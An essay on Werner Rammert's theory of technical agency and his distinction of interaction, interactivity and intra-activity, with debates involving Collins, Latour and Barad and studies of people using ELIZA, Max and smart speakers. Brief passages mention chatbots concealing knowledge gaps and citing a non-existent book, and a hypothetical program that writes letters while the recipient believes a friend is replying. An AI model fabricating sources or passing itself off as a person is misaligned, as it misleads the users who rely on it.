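# Werner Rammert's distinction of interaction, interactivity and intra-activity

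## Background: what Rammert means by agency

Werner Rammert is a German sociologist of technology who became a professor at the Technical University of Berlin in 1999. In *Where the action is*, Rammert (2008) asked where an action takes place and who or what carries it out once computer programs choose between options, learn from earlier cases and pass tasks on to other programs. He distinguishes three relations: interaction between human actors, interactivity between people and objects, and intra-activity between technical agents. This distinction needs a concept of agency that applies to people, machines and programs and allows for degrees.

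Rammert had in mind programs that sorted e-mail, compared prices, booked tickets and bought investments. Computer scientists called them "agents", a word with an older social meaning. A business agent or a spy acts on behalf of a principal but chooses the means. Programmers borrowed this arrangement, giving a program a task and leaving some of the steps to it. A technical agent is a machine or program that can choose among courses of activity while it carries out a delegated task. Agency, the wider term, means the capacity to contribute to an action, and it comes in levels.

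Rammert's view of agency draws on American pragmatism. In *Technik – Handeln – Wissen*, Rammert (2016) takes from the philosopher John Dewey the idea that one can tell who acts and what has an effect only from the situation. He therefore distrusts any definition that decides this beforehand, whatever the answer.

### People act, machines only function

In *Technik und Handeln* ("Technology and Action", 2002), Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer summed up the view they oppose in a slogan: people act, machines only function. This view, which reserves the word "action" for free beings, has a long history. For Immanuel Kant, human beings are autonomous because their will can give itself the moral laws it follows, regardless of outside forces. Franz Reuleaux, a nineteenth-century theorist of mechanical engineering, defined the machine in opposite terms, as a combination of parts that force one another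 through fixed movements. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster later called a completely determined system a "trivial machine".

Rammert grants that the opposition between human action and machine functioning may help to keep morality apart from causality, but he objects to using it in empirical studies of how technologies change and what people then do with them. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer dispute both sides of the opposition. They argue that people also function much of the time, because heredity, unconscious drives and social structure all narrow what they do, and much of it is routine. Some machines, in turn, no longer follow a single fixed sequence. Service robots, for example, steer around obstacles in busy rooms and find a charging station when their batteries run low.

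Philosophers who hold the dualist view consider talk of machine action a category mistake, meaning that it applies the word "action" to a kind of thing that cannot act. Rammert (2003) replied in *Technik in Aktion* that engineers and ordinary users already know that machines do not act as people do. He agreed that an autopilot has no legal responsibility for an aircraft's course, but called the point banal. He is interested in the fact that an agent-oriented program steers far more flexibly than older machinery did, a difference that is hard to describe well in purely mechanical terms.

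That reply shows that the vocabulary is useful, but not that machines literally act. Collins and Kusch (1998), a sociologist and a philosopher, develop the objection by dividing human action into two types. Mimeomorphic actions are those that people carry out in the same way in similar situations, such as swinging a golf club. Polymorphic actions ("polimorphic" in their spelling) are those that members of a community expect to vary with the social context, such as writing a love letter. According to Collins and Kusch, machines cannot act, but they can mimic mimeomorphic actions because copying the outward behaviour is enough. In *Ways of going on*, Collins, de Vries and Bijker (1997) attribute the boundary to socialisation, since nobody can master polymorphic actions without growing into a community. They also warn against confusing this obstacle with physical complexity, which puts some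 mimeomorphic actions out of machines' reach too.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer reply that Collins and Kusch assume their conclusion that machines do not act, because they define action as intended behaviour and then assume that "machines can merely behave". Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer also find the contrast too coarse, since much machine activity falls between repeating one algorithm and acting from an understanding of meaning.

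The charge of circularity holds against the claim that machines cannot act, which no machine performance could refute. It is less fair to the claim about mimicry, which makes a prediction that can fail. A love letter was a safer example in 1998 than it is now. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, credits neural networks and large language models with "startling improvements in language handling" and with the potential to keep up with changing human knowledge. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, compare how such models gather data with how scientists make knowledge. Part of the dispute was therefore empirical, as Rammert wanted it to be.

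His own solution follows Alan Turing, who replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of when people mistake a machine's answers for a human's. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer treat action the same way. They ask when and how people ascribe action to something and identify it as a possible actor, rather than whether machines can act at all. They add that the circle of recognised actors has grown before, as when the law extended legal capacity from human beings to associations and companies. This precedent is weaker than they suggest, because people still make a company's decisions, but it does show that the boundary between actors and non-actors is partly a matter of convention.

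### Five levels for technical objects

Rammert ranks machines and programs on a scale of performance, meaning how much they do by themselves, regardless of their purpose.

| Level | What the object does | Rammert's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passive | Moves only when something outside moves it | Hammer, punched card |
| Semi-active | Runs by itself in one respect | Machine tool, record player |
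| Re-active | Adjusts itself through feedback loops | Adaptive heating system |
| Pro-active | Starts activities through its own programs | Car stabilisation, help agent |
| Co-operative | Spreads the work over parts that coordinate themselves | Mobile robots, smart home |

A brake can be at any of these levels. In its simplest form, it is a passive mechanical tool. A small motor makes it a semi-active hydraulic machine, and a feedback instrument that measures what is happening makes it re-active. The brakes of high-speed trains such as the French TGV and the German ICE are pro-active because they monitor conditions inside and outside the system, compute the critical values and start braking on their own. If the brakes at different wheels also communicate with one another, they form a distributed, co-operative system. A level therefore applies to a particular piece of equipment under a precise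 description, not to brakes in general.

On the first two levels of his scale, "or even three", Rammert holds that talk of agency brings no new insight and that the mechanical vocabulary of operation and determined movement is completely sufficient. A hammer, for example, has a place on the scale, but there is no reason to call it an agent. The vocabulary of agency becomes useful when the parts of a system can behave in more than one pre-fixed way and when contact with other parts or with the environment changes what they do. He also wants some parts to search actively for new information, to select their behaviour or even to alter the frame within which they select it.

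An older argument about thermostats, which Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer recount, helps explain the hesitation over the re-active level. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, pointed out that one can consistently say a thermostat believes the room is too cold. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham answered that talking this way about such a simple device "does not buy us anything", because we understand the mechanism well enough to describe it more simply. For a complex system, the mechanical description becomes too long to use, and it is simpler to speak of beliefs and goals. If that is the test, the point at which such language becomes useful must depend on what the observer knows, so a brake engineer may manage with a mechanical description where the train driver cannot.

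An earlier version of the scale included a level above those in the 2008 version. In 2003 Rammert listed passive, active, reactive, interactive and transactive systems, and illustrated them with a drill. Multi-agent systems, whose programs coordinate with one another to solve a task, counted as interactive. He reserved "transactive" for systems that reflect on the relation between their ends and means and change it independently, and wrote that only human teams had done this so far. The 2008 scale stops at self-coordination. A mobile robot can reach that level, but this is weaker evidence of its likeness to people than the word "co-operative" might suggest.

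### Three levels for people, machines and programs

The five levels rank only technical objects. To compare objects with people, Rammert uses a model he developed with the sociologist Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer in 2002. They started from three features of human action named by the British sociologist Anthony Giddens. An actor makes a difference to a state of affairs or a course of events, could have acted otherwise at any phase, and can usually explain the action when asked. Giddens meant these as aspects of one concept, but Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer turn them into separate levels and admit in a footnote that this goes against his intention. They think Giddens got into difficulties because he also denied that action must always be intentional. These difficulties disappear if some actions need only the first feature, or the first two.

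They call the levels causality, contingency and intentionality, and each adds a criterion to the one below. At the level of causality, to act is simply to bring about a change, whether a brief disturbance or a lasting reorganisation. Actor-network theory, Bruno Latour and Michel Callon's approach that describes humans and nonhumans in the same terms, includes only this level.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer treat a bank clerk who hands over cash and a cash machine that dispenses it as equal on the level of causality, because all that matters there is that the customer gets the money. They apply a rule of fairness: in situations where we judge people only by the effect of what they do, we should not hold technology to a higher standard. The clerk and the machine still differ in how they handle change. If the customer suddenly wants a smaller sum, all in small notes, we expect the clerk to manage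 this, while the machine carries on with its program.

The size of the difference depends on the machine and on the clerk. By 2008 Rammert was describing cash machines that examine the client's identity and credit line, vary the number of notes, signal misuse and stop. People hand over banknotes by routine and reflect mainly when a problem interrupts them. He says that only five per cent of human activities involve reflected intentions. The figure looks like an illustration, since he introduces it with "if one would count", but his argument depends only on the share being small.

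Contingency is the capacity to act otherwise, and Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer distinguish two sides of it. One is the ability to respond to new circumstances. A ticket machine that rejects the new euro coins until somebody refits it lacks this ability. The other is the ability to change one's own behaviour, so that others cannot easily predict it. Players of the computer game Counter-Strike, they observe, could hardly tell whether an opponent was a program or a person. Contingency, too, comes in degrees, from choosing among a few given options, as in a bureaucratic procedure or an if-else rule in software, to learning and generating options of one's own.

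Rammert concedes most of the determinist objection that a program, given the same inputs and internal state, could never have acted otherwise. He wrote in 2003 that computer programs remain algorithms, and that the impression of relative autonomy comes from a programmed combination of determined systems. His notion of contingency is more modest than Kant's freedom. It requires a range of possible courses and that the other side cannot foresee which one will follow. A lottery drum is also unpredictable, but it does not have agency in this sense because it does not adapt to anything.

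Intentionality is the most contested level. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer accept that, in the ordinary sense of the terms, chess programs do not want to win and translation programs do not understand the words they handle. They instead assign behaviour to this level when the vocabulary of intentions is used to control or interpret it. Some software meets this definition by design. The programmers of a "belief, desire, intention" agent build these categories into its algorithm. The agent keeps a goal until it has reached it or found it unattainable, and an obligation until it has fulfilled it or the other party releases it. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer argue that with people, too, we infer hidden inner states from outward signs.

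Collins and Kusch could make the charge of circularity in return. If intentionality is a matter of which vocabulary is in use, machines count as intentional as soon as engineers or users adopt that vocabulary, and the conclusion again follows from the definition. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer partly see this danger. They warn that anyone who ignores society's settled understanding of who can act risks turning the debate into an academic glass bead game, and they are as wary of bold claims about robots as of blanket accusations of anthropomorphism. Rammert's three relations do not depend on winning this argument, because the change in how people deal with technology begins one level lower, at contingency. Rammert holds that once a technology reaches that level, people can no longer use it as an immediate instrument that executes commands, and interactivity replaces instrumental use.

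## The three relations and the line between them

Rammert uses "inter-agency" as the general term for relations between acting units, and in 2008 he divided it into three types. He defines interaction as the relation "between human actors", intra-activity as that "between technical agents" and interactivity as that "between people and objects". He also describes each type by the world it belongs to, a domain with its own inhabitants and rules.

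Interaction makes up the world of inter-subjectivity, the classical subject of the social sciences. This world consists of human actors with their expectations and communications, and institutions and cultural meanings structure it. Technical objects are not parties to interaction. A sociologist who works within this world sees a telephone as a neutral means to somebody's purpose, an irritation from outside society, or a mere carrier of meaning.

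Intra-activity constitutes the material world of inter-objectivity. Rammert's fuller wording is slightly broader than his list, because it covers relations between objects in general, "especially" those between technical agents. In 2003 he had assigned this world to natural scientists and engineers, who explain how objects affect one another, make those objects work, and leave out human subjects.

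Interactivity belongs to the hybrid world of interfaces and socio-technical systems. Rammert complains that the engineering sciences dominate the study of this world, with models that make the user resemble a machine. Ergonomists, for instance, treat the user as a body machine with a sensory mechanism. He suspects that social scientists withdrew from the field because they feared contact with material things, and he names media studies and science and technology studies as exceptions. What computer scientists call human–computer interaction is interactivity in his terms.

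The word "objects" makes this last definition very broad. In 2003 Rammert wrote of a hand drill's "Interaktivität" with the person holding it, while calling the drill a passive instrument. Elsewhere he reserves "interactivity" for dealings with technology that can act otherwise. The 2008 definition fits the broad sense, and in that text he treats instrumental use as one case of a wider relationship.

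### How later acts settle what an earlier one meant

Rammert explains interaction with the example of a wink, which he calls a "twinkling eye". The movement may be a bodily reflex or an invitation to flirt, and nobody can tell which from the movement alone. Following pragmatist social theory, he holds that an observer has to consider three acts together: the first person's movement, the second person's response and the first person's reaction to that response.

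| First act | Second act | Third act | What the first act turns out to have been |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eye twinkles | The other twinkles back | Twinkling and laughing | The opening of a flirt |
| Eye twinkles | The other twinkles back | Looking away | The same, but without interest in going on |
| Eye twinkles | The other looks away, ashamed | Looking away too | A nervous complaint that the other is too tactful to notice |

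Rammert says that one can label the first movement a causal effect, instinctive behaviour or a meaningful action only at the end of the sequence. Suppose that the eye twitched by reflex, the other person winked back and the first person laughed. By Rammert's rule, a flirt has begun and the twitch was its opening move, although nobody intended it. Because the rule does not require an intention at the start, it is easier to extend to machines. Rammert asks the same question about a sign that blinks on a computer screen. It could be a fault, a routine prompt to continue writing or a trace of spy software, and the user finds out by responding and watching what happens next.

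Three acts do not always settle whether a movement was a nervous tic or a genuine advance. Two people who both look away may be ignoring a tic or embarrassed by an advance, and a fourth act could overturn either reading. Rammert also conflates the cause of a movement with its social meaning. A neurologist could identify the reflex without waiting for anyone's response. This matters more for technical signs such as the blinking one, because inspecting their workings is a second way to identify them. A technician who examines the software can find the spy program before the user has done anything.

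### When to open the black box

For Rammert, a technical system may remain a black box, known only by its inputs and outputs, if its parts have low levels of agency and are tightly coupled, for instance in a fixed sequence. His examples in *Technik als verteilte Aktion* (2002) are a bell pull and the bell, a spring and the clockwork, and an accelerator pedal and the speed of the car. In each pair the first drives the second, and it would be absurd to say that they co-operate.

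The box has to be opened when the parts have higher levels of agency and are more loosely coupled. In his 2002 and 2003 papers, Rammert specifies that the parts must be able to respond to one another, vary their responses, and change their behaviour in the light of earlier experience and the present situation. Football robots meet this test if they can play a one-two pass instead of charging at the goal alone. So do multi-agent systems, in which one program takes a task from the user, another passes it on, brokers offer it round and groups of service programs carry it out. The programs swap roles and stop co-operating with particular partners after storing bad experiences with them. Rammert argues that once such a system has hundreds or thousands of agents, nobody can build or interpret it on the model of a classical machine.

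He wants sociologists to study these inner relations because they change what the user has to deal with. He writes that it matters whether people meet an encapsulated system or an ensemble of co-operating agents, and whether they meet a fixed hierarchy or an open network that learns from cases. For example, a traveller might ask a multi-agent system for the same ticket on two days and get two different offers because a broker program stopped dealing with one airline's program overnight. From outside, this looks like a malfunction. Someone who studied only the traveller and the screen would record the confusion accurately but could not explain it.

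The condition about loose coupling is doubtful, however. Rammert gives "complex and high risk systems" as an example of loosely coupled technology, and elsewhere cites the sociologist Charles Perrow on such systems. But Perrow argues nearly the opposite in his theory of accidents. In a nuclear power station, small faults combine in unforeseen ways, and tight coupling lets them spread before the operators can intervene. If loose coupling were necessary, sociologists could leave the station's inner workings unexamined, although its operators urgently need to know how its parts are affecting one another. It would be better to examine the relations between the parts whenever these can surprise the people outside, whether the coupling is loose or tight.

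Rammert admits that "intra-activity" is an unusual term. The prefix is also slightly misleading because it suggests the inside of a single system, while the definition also covers two programs that belong to different firms and bargain over a network, since both are technical agents. "Intra" makes sense if it means inside the technical side as a whole, behind the interface where people come into contact with it.

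### How the terms changed

Rammert traces "Interaktivität" to an essay he published in 1998 on Giddens and the "Heinzelmännchen", the gnomes of Cologne legend who finish people's work while they sleep. According to his later papers, he proposed the word there to separate relations between people and objects from social interaction between people. The sociologist Elena Esposito had already paired "Interaktion" and "Interaktivität" in the title of a 1995 article, which Rammert lists among his references.

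In 2002 Rammert used a different set of three terms. He described technology as in action towards the world, in interaction with other technical elements, and in interactivity with people and social systems. All three terms describe what technology does, and he mentioned relations among people only as a contrast. "Interaction" therefore referred both to people dealing with people and to machines dealing with machines.

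The 2003 paper kept this double use and added another complication. It used "interactivity" for the relation between machines and people, but "interactive" for a machine whose parts coordinate themselves. On Rammert's activity scale of that year, "interactive" was the step above "active" and "reactive", and he illustrated the steps with drills. An electric drill is active because it turns by itself at the push of a button. It becomes reactive if a sensor detects hard concrete and the drill switches itself to hammer action. An interactive drilling system would tunnel through rock by looking for its own way within a programmed corridor, while its sensors, motors and control programs continually adjusted to one another and to the surroundings, without necessarily involving a person.

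The 2008 vocabulary removes most of this confusion. "Intra-activity" now names the relations among technical agents, and the top of the new scale is called "co-operative" instead of "interactive". But Rammert does not use the new terms consistently. Later in the paper he still describes open systems as built up by "interactions between the software agents", and he recommends the vocabulary of "agency and interaction" for the world of objects.

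He kept the umbrella term, writing a chapter on analysing "constellations of collective inter-agency" for *Agency without Actors* (2012), a collection of essays on whether and how nonhumans act. His names for the types have been less stable. In *Doing Things with Words and Things* (2024), he writes of "intra-action" between physical and digital objects, and of interactivity at interfaces with "human actors and environmental factors", so interactivity there involves the environment as well as people. *Distributed Agency & Digital Technology* (2025), the English version of his German book on technology, action and knowledge, has "Human-Technology Interaction" in its subtitle, where the 2008 definitions would require "interactivity". Readers therefore can't rely on the word alone to tell which parties he means in a given passage.

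### Barad's intra-action

The change to "intra-action" in 2024 makes it easy to confuse Rammert's concept with that of Karen Barad, a physicist and philosopher who made the word a key term in the 2003 essay *Posthumanist Performativity*. Barad also uses "intra-activity", so the spelling does not distinguish the two theories. Rammert's 2008 paper does not cite Barad, and Rammert and Barad mean different things by these words.

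As Speed and Disley summarise Barad's idea, relations come before the things related, whereas in ordinary usage two things exist first and then interact. Barad developed the idea from the work of the physicist Niels Bohr, for whom objects have no inherently determinate boundaries. In Barad's account, things with definite boundaries, including people and machines, emerge from intra-action. In a commentary on the essay, Ruvalcaba de la Garza (2019) quotes Barad's statement that agency "is not an attribute whatsoever" but a doing.

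Rammert begins with units that an observer can already tell apart. He grades the agency of each and asks how they are connected, using "intra-activity" only for connections among the technical ones. Barad's term covers every relation, including those that involve people. Barad could not accept a classification that starts from the difference between people and machines, because that difference is one of the results Barad wants to explain. Rammert's version is easier to use in fieldwork, where a researcher needs to know what to observe, but it doesn't explain how the boundary between person and machine came about.

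### The dispute with Latour

Bruno Latour also does without the three relations, for a different reason. In actor-network theory, anything that makes a difference to a course of events is an "actant", and the researcher follows the links between actants without first dividing them into humans and things. Rammert credits Latour with bringing neglected objects into sociology. Rammert's publisher calls the programme of the 2025 book "post-ANT" (after actor-network theory), and the label fits because Rammert has adopted much of the theory he criticises.

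Rammert's main objection is to the concept of the actant, which comes from semiotics, the study of signs. As he understands it, an actant is whatever can correctly be the subject of a sentence. In "the pilot turned the aircraft" and "the wind turned the aircraft", the pilot and the wind have the same grammatical role. The differences in what pilots and winds actually do are then lost from the analysis or, as Rammert added in 2003, return uncontrolled in the descriptions. Krummheuer, who studies how people deal with machines, likewise notes that the theory attributes agency to humans and nonhumans without distinguishing kinds of agency.

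He also criticizes Latour for studying only the structure of ties and how allies are enrolled, not the interactions that produce and change those ties. This criticism is overstated. One of the founding studies of the approach, Michel Callon's 1986 account of scallop farming in St Brieuc Bay, follows marine biologists step by step as they try to establish a new way of breeding scallops. It also describes how the scheme broke down when larvae stopped attaching to the collectors and fishermen raided the protected stock. But Callon's account lacks the kind of detail in the wink example, where each act changes the meaning of the one before.

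Latour's best reply challenges the definition of interaction. *On Interobjectivity* (1996) compares baboons, which have to maintain their social order through constant face-to-face dealings, with people, who rely on things for much of this. A customer and a clerk at a post office can attend to each other because a counter, a window and some walls keep everyone else at a distance. On this view, a world of interaction without technical objects would suit baboons better than people. Latour later insisted that he had never claimed that humans and things were alike. He had only refused to assume in advance a divide between intentional human action and a world of material causes.

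Rammert had already conceded much of this. In 2003 he argued that the division into an intersubjective world of meaning and an interobjective world of causes rests on two illusions, about how autonomous people are and how completely technical objects are determined. He added that one cannot understand social relations without technical mediation by speech, writing or an artificial medium. Yet in 2008 he used the same two worlds to define interaction and intra-activity. The texts are compatible if the worlds describe how academic disciplines have divided their subject matter, and the relations are parts of a hybrid constellation, Rammert's term for a mixed ensemble of people, machines and programs. The post office would then contain both the interaction between customer and clerk and the interactivity each has with the counter and the scales. But on this reading interaction never occurs by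 itself, so it is too strong to say that it "constitutes" a world.

His point about uncontrolled differences still holds after the reply. Anyone who compares a porter with an automatic door-closer has to say how they differ, and without shared terms each researcher will make up their own. But Rammert's levels of causality, contingency and intentionality already supply such terms. The names of the three relations add nothing to them, and to use those names a researcher must first decide who is human, the sort of decision that Rammert, like Latour, otherwise dislikes making in advance.

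### Graded agency and relations sorted by kind

Rammert presents his model of agency as one that works "without any regard to the ontological status of the acting unit", but his three relations depend only on that status. The two are compatible, since he can assess the agency of all units by the same standard and still classify their relations by what kind of units they are. He needs a reason, however, for classifying the relations this way.

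His own example of computer games shows why. A player exchanges moves with an opponent who may be a person or a program. Suppose that the moves are the same in both cases and show the same level of agency. By the rule of the three acts, they also have the same meaning, since a move's meaning depends on what follows it and not on who made it. Yet the exchange is interaction if the opponent is a person and interactivity if it is a program. Rammert wavers on whether players can tell the difference. Early in the 2008 paper he writes that they "surely know" it, but care more about the interactivity they experience "during their interaction with both kinds of partners". Later he says that such games make it nearly impossible to tell the two apart.

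One possible reason for the line comes from the American pragmatist George Herbert Mead, on whom Rammert draws. In Mead's account, children first learn to take another person's role by playing at being mother or sister. They then apply the same skill to physical objects and so learn which are heavy, which move and which behave unexpectedly. If Mead is right, people deal with machines in a way they learned from people, and interaction deserves its own name because it comes first. But this account of how the ability develops does not show that an adult's exchange with a program must differ from the same exchange with a person.

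Researchers could instead classify each relation by how the people in it treat the other side. Krummheuer analysed three video recordings and found that people can treat a technology as a communication partner, as an active part of what they are doing or as an opponent. This approach would fit Rammert's view that agency is partly ascribed, and it would let researchers observe where the boundary lies.

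It would also have a serious drawback. Suppose someone exchanges letters for months with a supposed friend abroad, but a program writes all the replies. Judged by how the letter-writer treats the other side, this is interaction. By Rammert's definition, it is interactivity that the letter-writer has mistaken for interaction. His description is better because it lets us say that the letter-writer was deceived. Recognising the mistake requires a criterion that does not depend on what the participants believe, and the kind of party involved is such a criterion. But one cannot tell from the name of the relation how much the machine contributes, since a person's relations with the letter-writing program and with a hand drill are both called interactivity.

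## Interactivity in detail: from using a tool to dealing with a counterpart

In his 2002 and 2003 papers, Rammert distinguished three grades of relation between people and machines: instrumental, instructive-communicative and interactive-communicative. The grades are meant to separate using a hand drill from an exchange with a letter-writing program. They describe what passes between person and machine, not the machine's design or the person's behaviour alone.

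### The three grades

The instrumental grade covers tools and simple machines. A hammer's long shaft and heavy head already determine the blow, and turning the key of an older car sets off a spark and an explosion in a closed engine. The user relies on a fixed function, with no menu or dialogue. In Rammert's 2008 description, any unexpected reaction means the machine is out of order or the user is incompetent.

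At the instructive-communicative grade, the user has to instruct the machine before it does anything useful. Craftsmen once did this by turning wheels and adjusting gauges on a machine tool. Jacquard cards, paper strips and, from the 1940s, software turned instruction into a separate job. Rammert illustrates the difference with how people stop such machines. The operator of a large programmable plant shuts it down by entering an instruction, not by simply switching it off. The plant does much of the work by itself, but still follows the operator's instructions.

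At the interactive-communicative grade, the user's input is no longer a complete instruction. The system now helps make it precise through dialogue and decides how to carry out the task. Someone who asks a booking program for a cheap flight in May may have to answer questions about dates and luggage, and then receives an offer they could not have named in advance. Rammert notes that there are developers behind the system, so some of the control the user gives up goes to them.

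The relation reaches the highest grade of interactivity only when the other side can depart from what the user expects, which is contingency seen from the user's position. Rammert still calls dialogue with a program instrumental if the program only matches questions with standardised answers. The user is then operating it with symbols instead of levers.

The machine must depart from expectations while in working order, because even a hammer does something unexpected when its head flies off. Rammert's examples include software agents that adapt to the individual user or draw on statistics.

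### A brake without dialogue and a dialogue without contingency

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer illustrate interactivity with a car brake. When the driver presses the pedal, the on-board computer interrupts the command before it reaches the wheels. Within hundredths of a second, it compares the car's speed, its weight and the friction at all four wheels, which may be on ice. It then issues a new command intended to prevent a skid. Control over the braking is now distributed among microchips, programs and the driver.

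The brake fits awkwardly into the three grades. There is no dialogue, since the driver gives an instruction by pressing the pedal and is asked nothing in return. Yet the program determines how to carry the instruction out, as at the highest grade. The braking departs from the driver's expectations if the driver expects it to match the pressure on the pedal, but not if the driver expects the car to stop in a straight line. "Communicative" is therefore a poor name for the highest grade, because its most important feature, discretion over how to do the task, can exist without communication.

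Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA has the opposite combination. It played a psychotherapist in typed conversations by picking out keywords and inserting them into ready-made sentences. If a user wrote about a problem with their mother, it might reply with a request to hear more about the family. In 2002 and 2003 Rammert left ELIZA at the instrumental grade, as a case of questions and standardised answers. In 2008 he placed it at the beginning of the new relation, which arose when machines began to ask things like "Please, tell me what makes you so sad?", though he conceded that ELIZA brought "only marginal changes on the program's side".

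That concession explains the difference between the papers. The earlier verdict is based on what the program could do, while the later one is part of a history of the relation, in which users' reactions also count. Schrape (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, recounts that Weizenbaum had wanted to show that true dialogue between humans and machines was unfeasible, but some of his test subjects began to attribute emotions to the software. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer also describe Julia, a program that played a young hockey fan in text-based online role-playing games and that many of the less experienced players took for a person. They report that people sometimes treated both programs as social partners even when they knew they were dealing with a machine.

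Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer distinguish agency that people ascribe to a device from agency the device has as a property. Ascribed agency has an effect only by changing how people behave, and almost all of ELIZA's effects were of this kind. The brake, by contrast, changes the car's path even if the driver has never heard of it.

Ascription occurs too easily to mark the highest grade. In experiments by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, which Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer cite, people rated a computer more guardedly when they entered the rating on that computer than when they used another one. If people treat even an ordinary computer with tact, their tact, or even sympathy, is no evidence that the other side can act otherwise. Rammert's earlier classification of ELIZA therefore fits his own condition better.

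### Present chatbots

Chatbots built on large language models meet the condition much more clearly. They compose an answer from the context instead of filling a gap in a stored sentence, and the same request can produce different answers. A user who asks for a translation or for practice questions before an exam leaves the wording, the order and much of the content to the system. Weizenbaum could work out ELIZA's replies from the rules of his program, so it surprised only people who had not seen those rules. Schrape, who applies the work of Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer to current AI, points out that the outputs of neural networks are hard to reconstruct and explain even with considerable effort, because they depend on very many opaque internal parameters. A chatbot's answers can therefore differ from what even its developers expect.

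Schrape also mentions that such systems tend to conceal gaps in their knowledge, which fits the condition less well. Suppose a chatbot cites a book that does not exist. The user did not expect this, but it is hardly a choice among courses of activity in the sense Rammert intended. It is also not a breakdown like the hammer's, since the model produced the false reference by the same process as its correct ones. Rammert's condition does not distinguish unexpected behaviour that responds to the situation from unexpected behaviour that is merely wrong.

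The invented reference also shows that a person can use a machine of the highest grade as if it were of the lowest. A student who copies the reference into an essay treats the chatbot as a fixed function and never makes the enquiry that would expose the mistake. Rammert wrote in 2008 that with advanced technology the instrumental relation was fading or "only stage-managed as an illusion". A chatbot's fluent, confident answer can sustain that illusion.

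### Mead on taking the role of an object

Rammert uses Mead's account of role-taking to explain why people are ready to deal with objects as counterparts. According to Mead, children carry role-taking over from people to things. In Rammert's summary, children begin to distinguish their own body from outside objects, and moving objects from living ones, only after they have learned role-taking from people. Rammert concludes that socialisation includes dealings with physical and symbolic objects as well as with people.

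This supports his complaint about ergonomic models that treat the user as a body with sensors, since it implies that people bring social habits to a machine from the start. It also makes the reactions to ELIZA less puzzling. But it does not support a threshold at the highest grade. Children take the role of stationary objects too, so taking the role of a thing is not evidence that the thing can act otherwise. The role-taking is also one-sided, because a box does not take the role of the child who lifts it.

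Mead's better-known comparison, between two fighting dogs and two boxers who feint, helps to show what is missing. A feint works because the opponent is already acting on a guess about the next punch. Nobody can feint against a box, but users can feint against some software. Rammert described programs that draw conclusions from a user's behaviour, model that person's habits and expectations, and adjust accordingly. Someone who shares a music account can mislead such a program by playing nursery rhymes for a week. The program's model of the user is a limited counterpart to human role-taking, but it makes the relation two-sided in a way that Mead's account of children and objects does not require.

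### An opponent of unknown kind

Computer games are a borderline case because a player can feint against either a human or a computer-controlled opponent. Rammert contrasts an opposing figure in a game with a mobile crane and a machine that throws tennis balls. People can see what the crane and the ball machine are about to do, but they can't foresee the figure's next move, so it seems to be an autonomous counterpart.

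Suppose a woman loses nine rounds to an opponent she takes for a stranger in another city, then learns before the tenth that it is a program. By Rammert's definition, the relation was interactivity all along. Her discovery does not change what the program can do, but it may well change how she plays. She might stop sending friendly messages and start looking for a trick that works on it every time. If she finds one, the program becomes predictable to her, and she can use it almost as an instrument for scoring points.

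The opponent's capacities thus limit how high a grade the exchange can reach, but the player's treatment of the opponent influences which grade it does reach. Rammert gives the user less influence, writing that the features of software agents "force the user to conceive the relation" as if an intelligent partner were acting on the other side. Recordings of people with such devices show that users have more freedom than he describes.

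### Krummheuer's recordings

In *Technical Agency in Practice*, Krummheuer (2015) used conversation analysis, which follows recorded exchanges turn by turn to see how participants show what they take each other to be doing. Two of her three video recordings come from a public event in a department store, where visitors could type messages to Max, a human-sized figure on a large screen. Max answered with speech and gestures, and its dialogue system chose the utterances from a prepared stock. In a guessing game, Max asked yes-or-no questions about an animal the visitor had in mind.

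Max asked a visitor called Dave whether the animal had a mane. Dave typed "pardon?", leaned forward and listened while Max repeated the question word for word. After a pause of about two seconds he typed "no", and the game went on. Krummheuer suspects from the pause that Dave had still not understood and was playing along. Another visitor, Sonja, had trouble with the same question, but she stopped addressing Max for a few seconds and turned to ask the people behind her, "has it WHAT?" Several of them called out "mane", and she turned back to the keyboard and typed her answer.

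The third recording shows a woman with a brain injury trying out a walking aid that sways and does not go where she wants. Her physiotherapist calls it "a bit alive", and the woman agrees. Both treat the aid as an opponent to her walking, though neither speaks to it. In Rammert's terms, it is a simple instrument that does not suit its user, so people can ascribe a kind of agency even to technology of the lowest grade.

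Krummheuer concludes that agency is not a fixed property of an artefact and that whether people ascribe it can change from moment to moment. Three recordings of people trying unfamiliar devices cannot show how common such changes are in daily use, but Sonja's case shows that they happen. It also adds to the case of the game opponent, because neither the nature of the other side nor the user's belief about it can explain why Sonja's treatment of Max changed. She knew throughout that Max was a machine, and its abilities stayed the same, yet she changed how she treated it twice within one question.

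Krummheuer had already called such exchanges "hybrid exchanges" in a 2010 book on Max. Habscheid, Hector and Hrncal (2023), in *Human and Non-Human Agency as Practical Accomplishment*, explain that in a hybrid exchange it remains undecided what the participants treat the exchange as. People sometimes act as if they were talking to a partner and sometimes stress the difference, and a disruption can make them switch suddenly. Greif, Bammé and colleagues (2011), in *Die Natürlichkeit künstlicher Intelligenzen und Umwelten* ("The Naturalness of Artificial Intelligences and Environments"), give teasing as an example of how people treat a conversational agent neither clearly as a person nor clearly as something else. People tease the agent at their first meeting, which would be rude with a stranger, to find out how long it will go along with them like a normal person.

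Users also test whether a device can cope with the unexpected. Habscheid and colleagues filmed people setting up smart speakers at home. In one recording, the speaker suggests asking Alexa about the weather. The user instead asks about tomorrow's weather, stressing "tomorrow" and glancing at her partner, and receives a forecast. Until then the device had been giving the instructions and the user following them, a reversal of the instructive grade. By changing the question, she treated the speaker as somewhat flexible and took back the lead.

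Krummheuer addresses Rammert directly, but discusses his levels of agency rather than his three relations. She objects that in his scheme, as in actor-network theory, "the writing scientist (not the observed participants)" defines whether an artefact can act. She counters with the sociologist Thomas Luckmann, who treats the question as primarily cultural. His example is the Dobu of the western Pacific, who give yams the same status as people.

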